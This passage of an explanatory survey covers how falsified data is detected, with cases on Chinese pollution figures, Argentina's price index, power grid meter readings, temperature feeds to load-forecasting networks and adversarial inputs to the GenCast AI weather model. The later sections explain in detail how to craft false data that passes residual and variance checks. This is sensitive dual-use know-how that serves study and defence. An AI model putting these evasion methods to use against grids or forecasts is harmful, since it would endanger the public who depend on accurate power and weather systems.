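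The results for other pollutants fit the explanation that officials understated the readings that counted against them. PM10 determined the official index more than 90% of the time, so officials had less reason to understate the others. When monitoring was automated, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly.

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was positive and statistically significant at the 5% level in 33 of them, where chance alone would produce about two. In 12 cities it exceeded 75 µg/m³. Poorer cities and more polluted ones tended to have larger jumps.

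A model trained on the uncorrected record would learn a false jump in pollution in dozens of cities around New Year 2013 and 2014. Greenstone and colleagues tried to correct the record by training a neural network on the readings taken after automation and on haze and weather data, then using it to estimate what the earlier readings should have been. The corrected average is 29% higher than the reported one.

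The correction assumes that readings taken after automation are accurate, but automation, like a cryptographic signature, does not prevent tampering at the sensor. If a city understated its pollution by 40% before the switch and by 10% afterwards, the jump in its readings reflects only the difference, and the network learns the remaining 10% understatement as if it were correct.

### Hours when the usual relation broke

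Turiel and Kaufmann looked for tampering in the automated data by comparing official hourly PM2.5 readings from January 2015 to June 2017 in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenyang, Guangzhou and Chengdu with those of the US embassy and consulates. The ministry's website kept each reading for only 48 hours, so they took the official data from a private website that had been saving it.

For each city they averaged the readings of 8 to 12 official stations, most of them within 10 km of the US monitor, and gave the nearest stations the most weight. Then they estimated the usual relation:

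embassy reading = α + β₁ × official reading + β₂ × impulse + error

The impulse equals 1 in a single hour and 0 in all others. The program tests an impulse for every hour and keeps those that are significant at the 1% level. A positive β₂ means that the official stations reported less pollution in that hour than the embassy reading implied.

Turiel and Kaufmann answer the objection about location by using α and β₁ to account for any permanent difference between the sites, and they count only a temporary departure from that difference as evidence. Across the five cities, α was 4.42 µg/m³ and β₁ was 1.016, so when the official stations average 60 µg/m³, the embassy monitor should read about 65. They don't treat that difference as a sign of tampering.

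With 101,245 hours and a 1% significance level, chance should produce about 1,012 impulses. The program found 1,390, and 68% of them were positive. Positive impulses were also more common when the embassy recorded heavy pollution. Shanghai was the exception, with 189 impulses against 196 expected and no excess of positive ones.

Turiel and Kaufmann tested the method in places where they thought they knew whether anyone had tampered with the data. In Taiwan, where they suspected no tampering, they compared five pairs of stations, on average about 4 km apart. None had significantly more impulses than chance would produce. They also tested the method in Xinyu and Xinyang, two Chinese cities where environmental officials had hired people to tamper with one monitor in September and October 2017. The hired people stuffed cotton yarn into the sensors and sprayed them with mist. For those two months,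 the method found 106 impulses in Xinyu and 93 in Xinyang, compared with the 71 and 57 that chance would produce.

It also flagged several earlier periods in both cities, but none after October 2017. Turiel and Kaufmann conclude that the tampering had started before the authorities discovered it and ended with the punishment. Nobody has confirmed the earlier tampering. Most of the flagged periods fell between January and April, so the weather might be the cause, but the same months of 2018 had no excess.

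The case against the five large cities is weaker. An hour gets a positive impulse because the embassy reading is unusually high for what the city stations report, so these hours will tend to have high embassy readings even if nobody altered the data. An average of ten stations also varies less than one monitor, so a plume of smoke over the embassy raises the embassy reading but hardly moves the average. The Taiwanese control compares single stations with single stations, so it can't rule this out. The quiet months in Xinyu and Xinyang are better evidence, because the method compared one monitor with an average of others there.

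The impulses also have little effect on the averages. Their mean size, including the negative ones, was 12.89 µg/m³. Spread over all the hours, they lower the 30-month average by less than 0.2 µg/m³. Turiel and Kaufmann argue that officials wanted to lower their annual averages, but changes this small would hardly have helped them. There may have been more tampering in hours that did not stand out enough to get an impulse, or part of the excess may have some other cause.

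### When misreporting ended

Stoerk estimates that the understatement of pollution in Beijing's official figures probably ended in 2012. In Greenstone and colleagues' data, understatement fell in each city when it automated its monitoring, in most cases by January 2013 or January 2014. Turiel and Kaufmann argue that the earlier conclusion that understatement had ended is wrong, and that it continued in a different form until at least 2017. They also cite a study of the same five cities from 2013 to 2015, which found that official readings were no lower than American ones.

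Most of this disagreement arises because the designs could detect different kinds of misreporting. China abolished the blue-sky measure in 2013 and began judging cities by how much they cut their annual average particle levels. After that, changing a reading from 105 to 98 no longer brought a special reward, and automation made it harder. An official who wanted a lower annual average had to interfere with the sensor, preferably during the most polluted hours.

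There is direct evidence of tampering with air-pollution data in China. Caixin's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016) reports that, after a string of scandals, China made it a crime to manipulate monitoring equipment, for instance by putting filters on it. In early 2018 the environment ministry said it had caught officials in seven cities manipulating data during the previous year. Later that year the authorities charged 16 officials in a city in Shanxi province with tampering with monitors 53 times in twelve months. These cases show that misreporting in China continued after 2012, but it is much less certain whether it continued in Beijing and the other large cities.

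None of the three designs would have detected a city that understated every reading by 5%. The digits would still fit Benford's law, there would be no jump at automation, and in the hourly comparison the 5% would appear as part of the normal relation between the sites. Detecting it requires knowing what that relation would be without tampering. One way to find out is to place an independent monitor beside an official one for a few months. Another is to make the same comparison in places where the official figures are not under suspicion, as Alberto Cavallo did with prices.

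### Supermarket prices in Argentina

In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. According to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the government had earlier tried to identify the shops in the institute's sample. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% during 2007, while the inflation rate people expected in surveys reached 30% by the end of the year.

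Private economists began to publish their own estimates, but the government dismissed them because their samples were small. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, avoided this objection by collecting the price of everything that large supermarkets sold online. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, a program visited the supermarkets' websites, used the fixed layout of each page to find the price, and stored it. The data covered an average of more than 20,000 products per supermarket.

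To turn the prices into an index, Cavallo first calculated the average daily change in each category, such as milk:

R = [(p₁,today / p₁,yesterday) × … × (pₙ,today / pₙ,yesterday)]^(1/n)

If one of two brands of milk goes up by 4% and the other stays the same, R is √(1.04 × 1.00), or about 1.02, a rise of about 2%. Multiplying the daily values of R together gives an index for milk. Cavallo then combined the categories using the official weights, so different weights could not explain a gap between his index and the official one. He compared the result only with the official figures for food, drink and household goods, which made up about 49% of Argentina's consumer price index.

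Cavallo also applied the method to the largest online supermarkets he could follow in four other countries, because online prices might rise faster than prices elsewhere or one supermarket might be unusual. In Chile, average annual inflation was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures. In Venezuela, it was 27.43% online and 29.38% in the official figures. The online and official averages for Brazil and Colombia were also close.

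In Argentina, annual inflation was 20.14% according to online prices and 8.38% according to official figures. If the method exaggerated inflation in general, it should have done so in the other four countries too. Those countries are an imperfect control because they can't rule out a peculiarity of Argentine supermarkets, and Cavallo had to leave out the official weights in Venezuela because he couldn't sort the products into categories. But they do provide an estimate, missing from the Chinese comparisons, of how far the two sources differ when nobody is thought to be tampering.

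Cavallo also checked several explanations that would apply only to Argentina:

- A second shop, which sold only online and to richer customers, also had much higher inflation than the official rate.
- Goods under government price controls rose about as fast as the rest over time, because shops raised prices quickly once each control ended.
- A basket of 45 basic foods, which he matched to the one INDEC used for measuring extreme poverty, rose by 91% by March 2011. INDEC reported 31%.

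The official food basket figures were further evidence. In March 2008, farmers protesting an export tax blocked roads, and food became scarce. Online food prices rose steeply and later fell, but the official cost of the basket hardly changed.

The official rate rose and fell with the online rate from year to year, but at a much lower level. Cavallo found that he could reproduce the official index quite well by taking one third of the online inflation rate each day. He suspects that somebody changed the totals near the end of the calculation, where only a few people would have to know, and left the thousands of individual prices alone. The pattern in the data makes this plausible, but he had no evidence from inside the institute.

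Argentina's official index missed about 0.84 percentage points of inflation a month, and these small errors accumulated. By March 2011 the online index had risen by more than 100% and the official index by 35%. A supermarket's sale could easily produce a 0.84-point difference in a single month, and sales made Colombia's online index drop for about a week every quarter. But prices return to their trend when a sale ends, while the missing inflation in Argentina was never made up. A government that wanted to keep the difference between the indexes within the normal range would have had to stop understating inflation after a few months or let the official index catch up later.

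The false prices also distorted other statistics. Using the online prices, Cavallo estimated that 6.69% of the population lived in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with the official 2.5%. He estimated economic growth in the year to March 2011 at 0.5%, while the government reported about 10%.

Argentina's government could not easily stop a program in the United States from reading public web pages, but it could put pressure on people at home. In February 2011, several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. Seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing theirs. The government could also have put pressure on supermarkets. If it had made the ones Cavallo was following post false prices online, his reference data would have been wrong without any change to his program.

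### The embassies stop publishing

The US State Department stopped publishing air readings from more than 70 embassies and consulates on 4 March 2025. A message sent to staff that day, quoted in CBS News' *State Department suspends reporting air quality levels*, gave no date for the return of live data. The department said it stopped because of a lack of funds for the network that carried the data, according to The Independent's *Scientists around the globe raise concerns*, and told the posts to keep their monitors running.

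Accounts differ on what happened to the older readings. SpaceWar, a news site, reported that the department said they would stay on a US Environmental Protection Agency site. About a week later, the journalist David Stanway reported that more than 17 years of data had disappeared from AirNow, the government's public air-quality site. Eos' *Air Quality Data from U.S. Embassies Removed* (2025) noted that copies might survive on other platforms.

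The live readings had not returned by mid-September 2026. In NPR's *Air pollution spiked after the Trump administration stopped embassy monitoring* (2026), the State Department said it was in the process of restoring public reporting but gave no date.

Estimates of the loss depend on what counts as monitoring. The journalist Rebecca L. Root writes that 36 countries lost their only public readings from a reference-grade monitor, an accurate type used as a standard for other monitors, and that 17 of them had no other public air data. Hasan and Myllyvirta, in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, count 44 countries with weaker monitoring and six with none.

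Satellites are the obvious substitute for the embassy monitors because they cover every country. NPR reports that Zoey Yiyuan Zhou and colleagues used satellite data to compare 46 cities before and after the embassies stopped publishing their readings. Three to four months after publication stopped, the satellite measure of pollution was up by about 30% on average, which the researchers estimate corresponds to only about a 4% rise in PM2.5 near the ground. Haze measured by satellite can therefore change much more than the air people breathe, and checking an official PM2.5 figure to within a few per cent would require a very reliable way to convert satellite measurements into ground-level PM2.5. If the embassies kept their monitors running, their unpublished readings could one day be used to test Zhou's estimate.

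The two satellites that Greenstone and colleagues used belong to NASA, so the US government, which stopped publishing the embassy readings, also controls the satellite data.

Cheap sensors can fill gaps in ground monitoring, but they must be compared regularly with a reference-grade monitor to stay accurate. Root spoke to groups in Ghana and the Democratic Republic of Congo that had calibrated their sensors with the embassy data and now have nothing to calibrate them against.

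A new reference-grade monitor costs $15,000 to $40,000 to buy and about $15,000 a year to run, or roughly $90,000 to $115,000 over five years. The University of Chicago's Air Quality Fund pays for monitors, and more than 75% of applicants in its current round proposed projects in countries that had lost an American monitor. The fund supports both governments and community groups, but a government's own monitor would not be an independent reference for that government's figures.

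## Meter readings and temperature data in electricity grids

An electricity grid's control centre receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters. These readings are related by physical laws, since the power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out. Operators can therefore check the meters against each other, using readings from the rest of the network as the reference data for any one meter. In the Chinese comparisons the reference monitors belonged to another government, but these meters all report to one control centre. Grid operators also rely on outside data, such as the temperature forecasts that AI models use to predict electricity demand.

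### Estimating the state of the network

A bus is a point where power lines, generators or customers connect, usually at a substation. The state of the network is the set of voltages at all its buses. The DC model, a simplified version of the physics, includes only the phase angle of each voltage, which is how far its alternating cycle runs ahead of or behind the cycle at a reference bus. In this model, the power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends, so an operator who knows every angle can calculate the flow on every line.

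Most meters measure power rather than angles, so a computer has to work backwards from the readings. It uses the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown angles and e is the list of meter errors. H is a matrix with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. The operator derives it from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. Because there are more readings than unknowns and the readings contain errors, no set of angles fits them all exactly. The computer chooses the estimate x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between z and Hx̂, with more weight given to accurate meters.

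The differences that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residuals. The operator suspects bad data if their overall size ‖z − Hx̂‖ exceeds a threshold τ. If the errors are normally distributed and each residual is divided by its meter's standard deviation, the sum of the squared residuals follows a χ² distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so the operator can set τ to give any chosen false alarm rate. After an alarm, operators commonly remove the reading with the largest scaled residual and estimate again.

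### False readings that agree with each other

Suppose there are two unknowns, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3. One meter measures x₁, another measures x₂ and a third measures the difference x₁ − x₂. The table, which omits the small random errors, shows what happens when someone tampers with the meters.

| Tampering | Three readings | First − second − third | Estimates of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 2 | 0 | 5 and 3 |
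| Add 1 to the first | 6, 3, 2 | 1 | 5.67 and 3.33 |
| Add 1 to the first and the third | 6, 3, 3 | 0 | 6 and 3 |

If each meter has a random error of 0.1, the quantity in the third column has a standard deviation of 0.17. Adding 1 to the first reading alone creates a discrepancy of almost six standard deviations, which the check will almost certainly detect. The check will not show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals have the same size. Adding 1 to both the first and third readings creates no discrepancy, because untampered meters would give exactly the same readings if x₁ were 6.

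Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same trick works on a network of any size. Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimate then shifts from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

These residuals are the same as before, so if the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass too, no matter how large c is or where the operator sets the threshold. In the example, c is (1, 0) and a is (1, 0, 1).

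A trusted instrument that measures x₁ and that the attacker can't reach would reveal the false value. Suppose it also has an error of 0.1 and reads 5. The estimate from the three meters has an error of about 0.08, so the difference between the instrument and the estimate should have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The actual difference is 1, or 7.7 standard deviations. But this instrument checks only x₁. An attacker who knows about it can add 1 to the second reading and subtract 1 from the third, which raises the estimate of x₂ to 4 and leaves the estimate of x₁ unchanged.

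### What the attacker has to know and control

To calculate a, the attacker needs H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service for maintenance or equipment fails. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker must also alter the right combination of readings, either at the meters, many of which are in guarded substations, or later, before the control centre uses them.

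An attacker may need to tamper with only a few meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the longer journal version, simulated the attack on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. In each grid, four meters were enough to introduce some undetectable error, and an ordinary computer found them in about a tenth of a second at most. This is probably because each grid has a bus at the end of a single line. Changing the angle there affects only four readings: the power at that bus, the power at its one neighbour, and the readings at the two ends of the line.

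An attacker who wants a particular error in a particular unknown usually has to control more meters. On the 300-bus grid, which has 1,122 meters, about 10 were enough in most cases and 27 in the worst case. The attack is much harder for attackers who can't choose their meters. When they controlled a random 30% of the meters, an undetectable attack existed in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and 10% on the 118-bus grid. An undetectable attack always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters. In the three-meter example, any two meters are enough.

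An attacker who controls too few meters to make the false readings perfectly consistent can still exploit the test's tolerance. Liu and colleagues call this a generalized attack. In the example, adding 0.3 to the first reading alone raises the estimate of x₁ by 0.2, and an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off only about 10% of the time. The threshold limits the error this attack can cause, but there is no limit for an attacker who controls enough meters.

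The 2009 paper argued that grid security needed a review because of its results. The 2011 version is more cautious, and says that such attacks are strictly limited by real-world constraints and pose no immediate threat. It adds that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the DC model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

More recent work weakens two of these reassurances. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, studied the full AC model, in which the relation between voltages and readings is nonlinear. The residual measures the distance from the actual readings to the nearest physically possible set. An attacker who shifts the readings from one possible set to another leaves that distance unchanged, just as in the DC model.

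Xiao and Weng also argue that the attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the grid. They trained a neural network on past readings to learn which combinations of readings are possible. An ordinary neural network can reproduce every genuine reading and still generate impossible ones when someone shifts its internal values, so they built the general form of the power equations into theirs. They tested the method on simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. The attacker still needs past readings, but they note that utilities increasingly send their data to outside companies for analysis.

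*Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group behind the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid spent months collecting operational details before the attack. The group cut off power directly and did not need to falsify a state estimate.

### Protected meters, phasor units and altered lines

If the operator makes some meters tamper-proof, the attacker has to choose a false state that leaves those readings unchanged. In the example, protecting any two of the three meters fixes both unknowns, so no such state exists. In *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* (2010), Bobba, Rogers and colleagues found that protecting a set of basic measurements, just large enough to determine the whole state, is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks. On the 300-bus grid, this means protecting roughly 300 of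 the 1,122 meters. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) addresses a narrower version of the problem, in which the operator protects only the most important unknowns and looks for the least expensive set of meters that will do so.

Phasor measurement units come close to the trusted instrument in the example. They measure the voltage and its phase angle at a bus, and use GPS time so that angles from distant places can be compared. Lakshminarayana and colleagues warn that the units may be vulnerable to false GPS signals. On a 50 Hz grid, a clock error of one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. Even a utility with many units could depend on a single outside source for the time.

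How the operator uses a trusted reading also matters. Suppose a trusted reading on the 300-bus grid differs from the estimate by 7.7 standard deviations. A direct comparison with a limit of three standard deviations will nearly always catch the discrepancy. If the operator instead includes the reading in z and relies on the overall test, the discrepancy adds about 60 to a sum of squares that is normally around 820 and varies by about 40. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm will go off less than half the time. A detector that uses the largest single residual would avoid this problem.

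This dilution may partly explain a disappointing simulation in *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021), which added data from 13 phasor units, one for every three buses, to the state estimate. For all but one of the false voltages tried at one bus, the attack was about as likely to pass as without them, or slightly more likely.

The operator can also change H, an approach called moving target defence. Devices attached to power lines can alter the lines' reactance, which is their opposition to changes in current. An attacker who still uses the old H will then calculate the wrong a.

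Suppose such a change in the example makes the third meter read 1.2 times the difference between x₁ and x₂. An attacker who adds 1 to the first and third readings leaves a discrepancy of 0.2, because the third reading should have gone up by 1.2. That is only about one standard deviation, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off about 2% of the time. To catch the attack half the time, the operator would have to raise the factor from 1.2 to about 1.8. No factor would reveal an attack that adds 1 to both the first and second readings, because the difference between them stays the same.

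Real grids have similar limits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana and Yau, 2018) shows that random changes to the lines can't guarantee detection. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) identifies a network structure in which every set of changes leaves some attacks undetectable. The changes also cost money, since operators normally set their lines to keep costs or losses low. According to *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), changes that expose more attacks generally cost more. An attacker who notices the changes can also start learning the new settings, so the operator has to keep changing them.

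### Temperature data and load forecasts

State estimation describes the grid as it is now, but operators also have to decide a day ahead which power stations to run. To do this, they forecast the load (the total demand for electricity) from past load, the calendar and the weather. The weather data often comes from an outside company over the internet, so an attacker may be able to alter it without breaking into the grid's own systems.

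Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on Swiss data from January 2015 to May 2017. They trained three kinds of neural network on hourly load and on weather forecasts for several Swiss cities from Dark Sky, a commercial service that has since closed. To mislead the trained models, they tampered with the temperature inputs using a program that calculated whether a small rise or fall in each temperature would push the load forecast in the desired direction. The program then changed the temperature accordingly, up to a fixed limit.

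They assumed that the attacker does not know the model's internal parameters. In the "learn and attack" method, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses it to work out the temperature changes, and hopes they also mislead the real model. In the other method, the attacker queries the real model with slightly different temperatures and observes how its forecast changes. The table gives the average percentage error when no temperature changed by more than 4 °F (2.2 °C).

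| Model | Untampered data | Substitute model | Queries to the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM network | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

Temperature changes of at most 1 °F (0.6 °C) moved the recurrent network's forecast by over 500 MW in some hours. Swiss load in the data is usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so 500 MW is 5 to 8% of the total. However, Chen and colleagues trained the substitute model on the same data as the real one, and they say that less data or different data could make the attack weaker.

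Forecasts that are too low do more harm than those that are too high because the operator may schedule too few generators. Chen and colleagues simulated ten weeks of operation in which an attacker lowered the forecasts by changing temperatures by up to 4 °F. The simulated operator had to cut off some customers on 19 of the 70 days in the substitute-model attack and on 22 in the query attack. These counts probably overstate the danger to a real grid because the simulation had only seven generators, no imports, and no way to start another generator at the last minute. Chen and colleagues also don't report how often customers would have lost power with untampered forecasts.

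The consequences could be worse after a blackout, when there is little spare power. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied plans for reconnecting customers step by step using small local generators. Their attack program alters only the few weather inputs that affect the load forecast most. In a simulated local network with 123 buses, this made some steps of the plan impossible because the generators could not meet the real demand or could not increase their output fast enough. They note that weather data often reaches utilities without strong cryptographic authentication. Signing the data would be an inexpensive way to stop tampering between the weather company and the utility.

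An attacker can also poison the load history used to train a model. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) raises or lowers a random share of past load values by a set percentage, then applies a filter that looks for outliers without any outside reference. As with the Chinese pollution figures, a uniform 5% cut would not stand out, so the utility would need to compare the load history with another record, such as the output of the power stations.

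### Checking one weather service against another

A utility could compare the temperatures it receives with those from a second public weather service. How much tampering this would catch depends on how much the two services' forecasts normally differ. The utility can measure that difference by storing both forecasts for a few months. The table shows the chance that a single altered temperature raises an alarm set at three standard deviations, for three assumed values of the normal spread.

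| Normal spread between services | Alarm threshold | Change of 1 °F (0.6 °C) | Change of 4 °F (2.2 °C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 1.5 °C | 3% | 93% |
| 1 °C | 3 °C | 0.7% | 22% |
| 2 °C | 6 °C | 0.4% | 3% |

The second service would be a good check on changes of 4 °F only if the two services normally agree to within about half a degree. It would rarely catch a change of 1 °F in a single temperature. However, an attacker who alters many temperatures is more likely to be caught. If the differences between the services have a spread of 1 °C, changing five temperatures by 4 °F would raise at least one alarm about 70% of the time, and changing 24 almost always would. These estimates optimistically assume that the differences are independent from hour to hour. The method of Chao and colleagues changes only a few inputs, so it would give the utility fewer chances to notice.

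Averaging the differences over several weeks may not help either, because the attack sets the direction of each change separately, so rises and falls can cancel out. The changes still widen the spread of the differences. If the normal spread is 1.5 °C, random-looking changes of 2.2 °C in both directions increase it to about 2.7 °C, which should be clear within a day. Changes of 0.6 °C increase it only to 1.6 °C, and detecting that would take about 1,000 independent hourly comparisons, or six weeks.

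An attacker who can read both services can also exploit existing differences between their forecasts. If the alarm goes off when the forecasts differ by 3 °C, and the utility's main service forecasts 1 °C more than the second one, the attacker can lower the main forecast by almost 4 °C without raising an alarm.

Comparing the load forecasts may work better. The utility would run its model twice, once with each service's temperatures. A change of 0.6 °C is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between weather forecasts, but the resulting 500 MW change in the load forecast is about four times the model's usual error. Ordinary differences between the services would also change the load forecast, though probably by much less, because nobody has chosen them to push it in one direction. The utility would have to measure their effect on past data before setting a threshold. It could also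 give the model the average of the two services' temperatures, which would halve any change an attacker makes to one of them.

### Services with a common supplier

Many weather apps and data companies start from the same few global forecasts, such as those of the US National Weather Service and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and adjust them for local conditions. Two services with different names may therefore share most of their errors.

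Suppose each service's forecast has an error of 1.5 °C from a shared global forecast and another 0.5 °C from its own adjustments. Each is then typically wrong by about 1.6 °C, but they differ from each other by only about 0.7 °C. Because they agree so closely, the utility can set a low alarm threshold for the difference between them. If someone alters one service's data on its way to the utility, a change of 2.2 °C in one temperature would raise an alarm more than half the time. If someone instead alters the global forecast by 2.2 °C, both services pass on the same error and the difference between them does not change. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that this is a realistic concern by demonstrating that corrupted observations can mislead AI weather models.

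A utility can test whether the two services share a supplier by comparing their past forecasts with the temperatures later measured and checking whether their errors are correlated. In this example, the correlation would be 0.9. A high correlation does not prove that they share a supplier, since some weather is hard for everyone to predict, but it does make their agreement weak evidence that either is right. The utility's own thermometers are a more independent reference. Their readings can show by tomorrow evening that today's forecast was wrong, but the power stations will already have run on the schedule based on that forecast.

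## Satellite observations fed to AI weather models

Comparing two weather services helps little if both start from the same corrupted global forecast. Global forecasts start from observations by satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations in many countries. AI models now produce some of these forecasts, and researchers have shown in simulations that very small changes to the input can make such a model miss a storm or forecast a false one.

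Nobody has yet seen such an attack outside simulations, according to the white paper *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (2026). Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic wrote it at the IT company Eviden under a contract with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Two ECMWF staff members reviewed it, but it does not give ECMWF's official view.

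### Merging observations into one grid

A global model needs a value for every variable at every point of a regular grid, and few instruments sit exactly on a grid point. Weather services therefore merge the observations into a single gridded state, a step called data assimilation. They start from a short forecast made from the previous state and adjust it to fit the new observations, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. With one forecast value and one reading, the calculation is

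merged value = forecast + w × (reading − forecast), where w = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here σ_b is the typical error of the forecast, which meteorologists call the background error, and σ_o is the typical error of the reading. If the forecast is 10 °C with an error of 1 °C, and a satellite reads 12 °C with an error of 2 °C, then w is 0.2 and the merged value is 10.4 °C. Someone who raises the satellite reading by 2 °C raises the merged value by 0.4 °C.

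Weather services screen observations before merging them. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* describes two main kinds of rule. One tests whether observations are consistent in time and space, much like the neighbour checks on ground stations, and the other tests whether a value is reasonably close to the best available estimate. In the example, differences between an untampered reading and the forecast have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or 2.2 °C. A limit of three standard deviations would reject fewer than 2% of readings raised by 2 °C, because the service has to accept natural errors of the same size.

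Satellites supply about 90% of the data that goes into the merged state. A satellite in polar orbit can scan the whole Earth in about 12 hours. About 100 weather satellites contribute to ECMWF's system, and their operators include American, European, Chinese, Indian and Japanese agencies. One government's satellite can serve as a reference for checking another's. But any of these governments could alter its own data before sharing it, and a cryptographic signature would not reveal the change.

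### False extremes in GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Erik Imgrund, Thorsten Eisenhofer and Konrad Rieck attacked GenCast, an AI weather model from Google. GenCast takes the two latest gridded weather states and generates the state 12 hours later by refining random noise in 40 steps. It then feeds its output back in to forecast further ahead. At the resolution they used, each state has 65,160 grid points and more than 5 million values.

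The researchers chose 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each site they picked a random time in 2022 and tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead. Their program uses the model's internal weights to calculate which small changes to the input would push the forecast towards that extreme. For each variable, the changes must average zero and their standard deviation must stay below a limit.

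Imgrund and colleagues set the threshold for an extreme from historical data. At each grid point, they took the largest departure from normal in each year and calculated the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima. They then averaged this value over the globe. A departure this large would occur roughly once a century at a typical place.

| Variable | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Average change in the forecast at the maximum noise increase (0.25%) |
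|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | About 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | Below 0.05% | 221 mm |

Sites farther from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but on average even the hardest locations needed less than the maximum.

The researchers also tried to hide three disasters by changing the input two and a half days before each one peaked. GenCast had correctly forecast heavy rain over land from Cyclone Amphan in 2020, but with the altered input it forecast that the storm would drop its rain at sea and weaken before landfall. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the altered forecast moved the landfall away from New Orleans. The third attack removed the 2006 European heat wave from the forecast but overshot, producing temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. A forecaster would probably notice such cold in summer, though an attacker could aim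 for a more believable temperature. The researchers chose these three examples, so the results don't show how often hiding a disaster would work.

### How much noise the attack adds

The paper uses "noise increase" in two ways. In some places 0.25% appears to be the size of the noise the attacker adds, and in others it is the rise in the total noise. If the natural error has standard deviation σ and the attacker adds independent noise with standard deviation ε, the total is √(σ² + ε²). Added noise of 0.25% of σ therefore raises the total by only 0.0003%. To raise the total by 0.25%, the attacker has to add noise of about 7% of σ.

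The published detection rates settle which meaning is right. If the added noise were at most 0.25% of σ, a test on the total variance could hardly distinguish tampered data from untampered data, even with all 5 million values. It would flag attacks on wind, temperature and rain at practically the same rate. The actual rates were about 3% for wind and temperature and 0.2% for rain, so the percentages must refer to the rise in the total. An attacker who wants to produce a false extreme in wind or temperature therefore has to add noise of about 4% of σ. (If the percentages refer to the total variance instead of the standard deviation, 4% becomes 3%, and the maximum of 7% becomes 5%.)

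In the abstract's claim that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, the percentage reflects the size of the noise increase, not the number of values changed. The program can slightly change every value on the grid.

### A test of the total variance

To find out whether a defender could notice the extra noise, Imgrund and colleagues assumed that natural errors follow a normal distribution and that the attacker's noise is independent of them:

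merged value = true value + N(0, σ²) + N(0, ε²) = true value + N(0, σ² + ε²)

N(0, σ²) is a random error with mean zero and variance σ². The researchers gave the defender a large advantage by assuming that σ² is constant and exactly known. In its standard form, a chi-square test of variance adds up the squared errors of n values and divides by the natural variance:

T = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / σ²

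Without tampering, T has a mean of n and a standard deviation of √(2n). Tampering multiplies its mean by 1 + ε²/σ², so a very high T raises an alarm. A real weather service could not calculate T exactly because it doesn't know the true value at any grid point.

For each target, the researchers estimated the smallest noise increase that would produce an extreme forecast, then calculated the chance that the test would detect it. They did the same for two earlier attacks, AdvDM (designed for image generators) and DP-Attacker (designed for robot control).

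| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Over 99.99% | 99.92% | Over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| New attack | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The earlier attacks are easier to detect because they need more noise to have the same effect.

How well the test works depends on the noise increase and the number of values, n. If the total standard deviation rises by a small fraction p, T rises by about p√(2n) times its standard deviation. The next table shows the chance of an alarm at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, assuming all errors are independent. The first results column corresponds to one variable at every grid point, and the last is close to the whole state.

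| Noise increase | 65,160 values | 1 million values | 5 million values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 7% |
| 0.08% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 0.25% | 1.4% | 67% | Over 99.9% |

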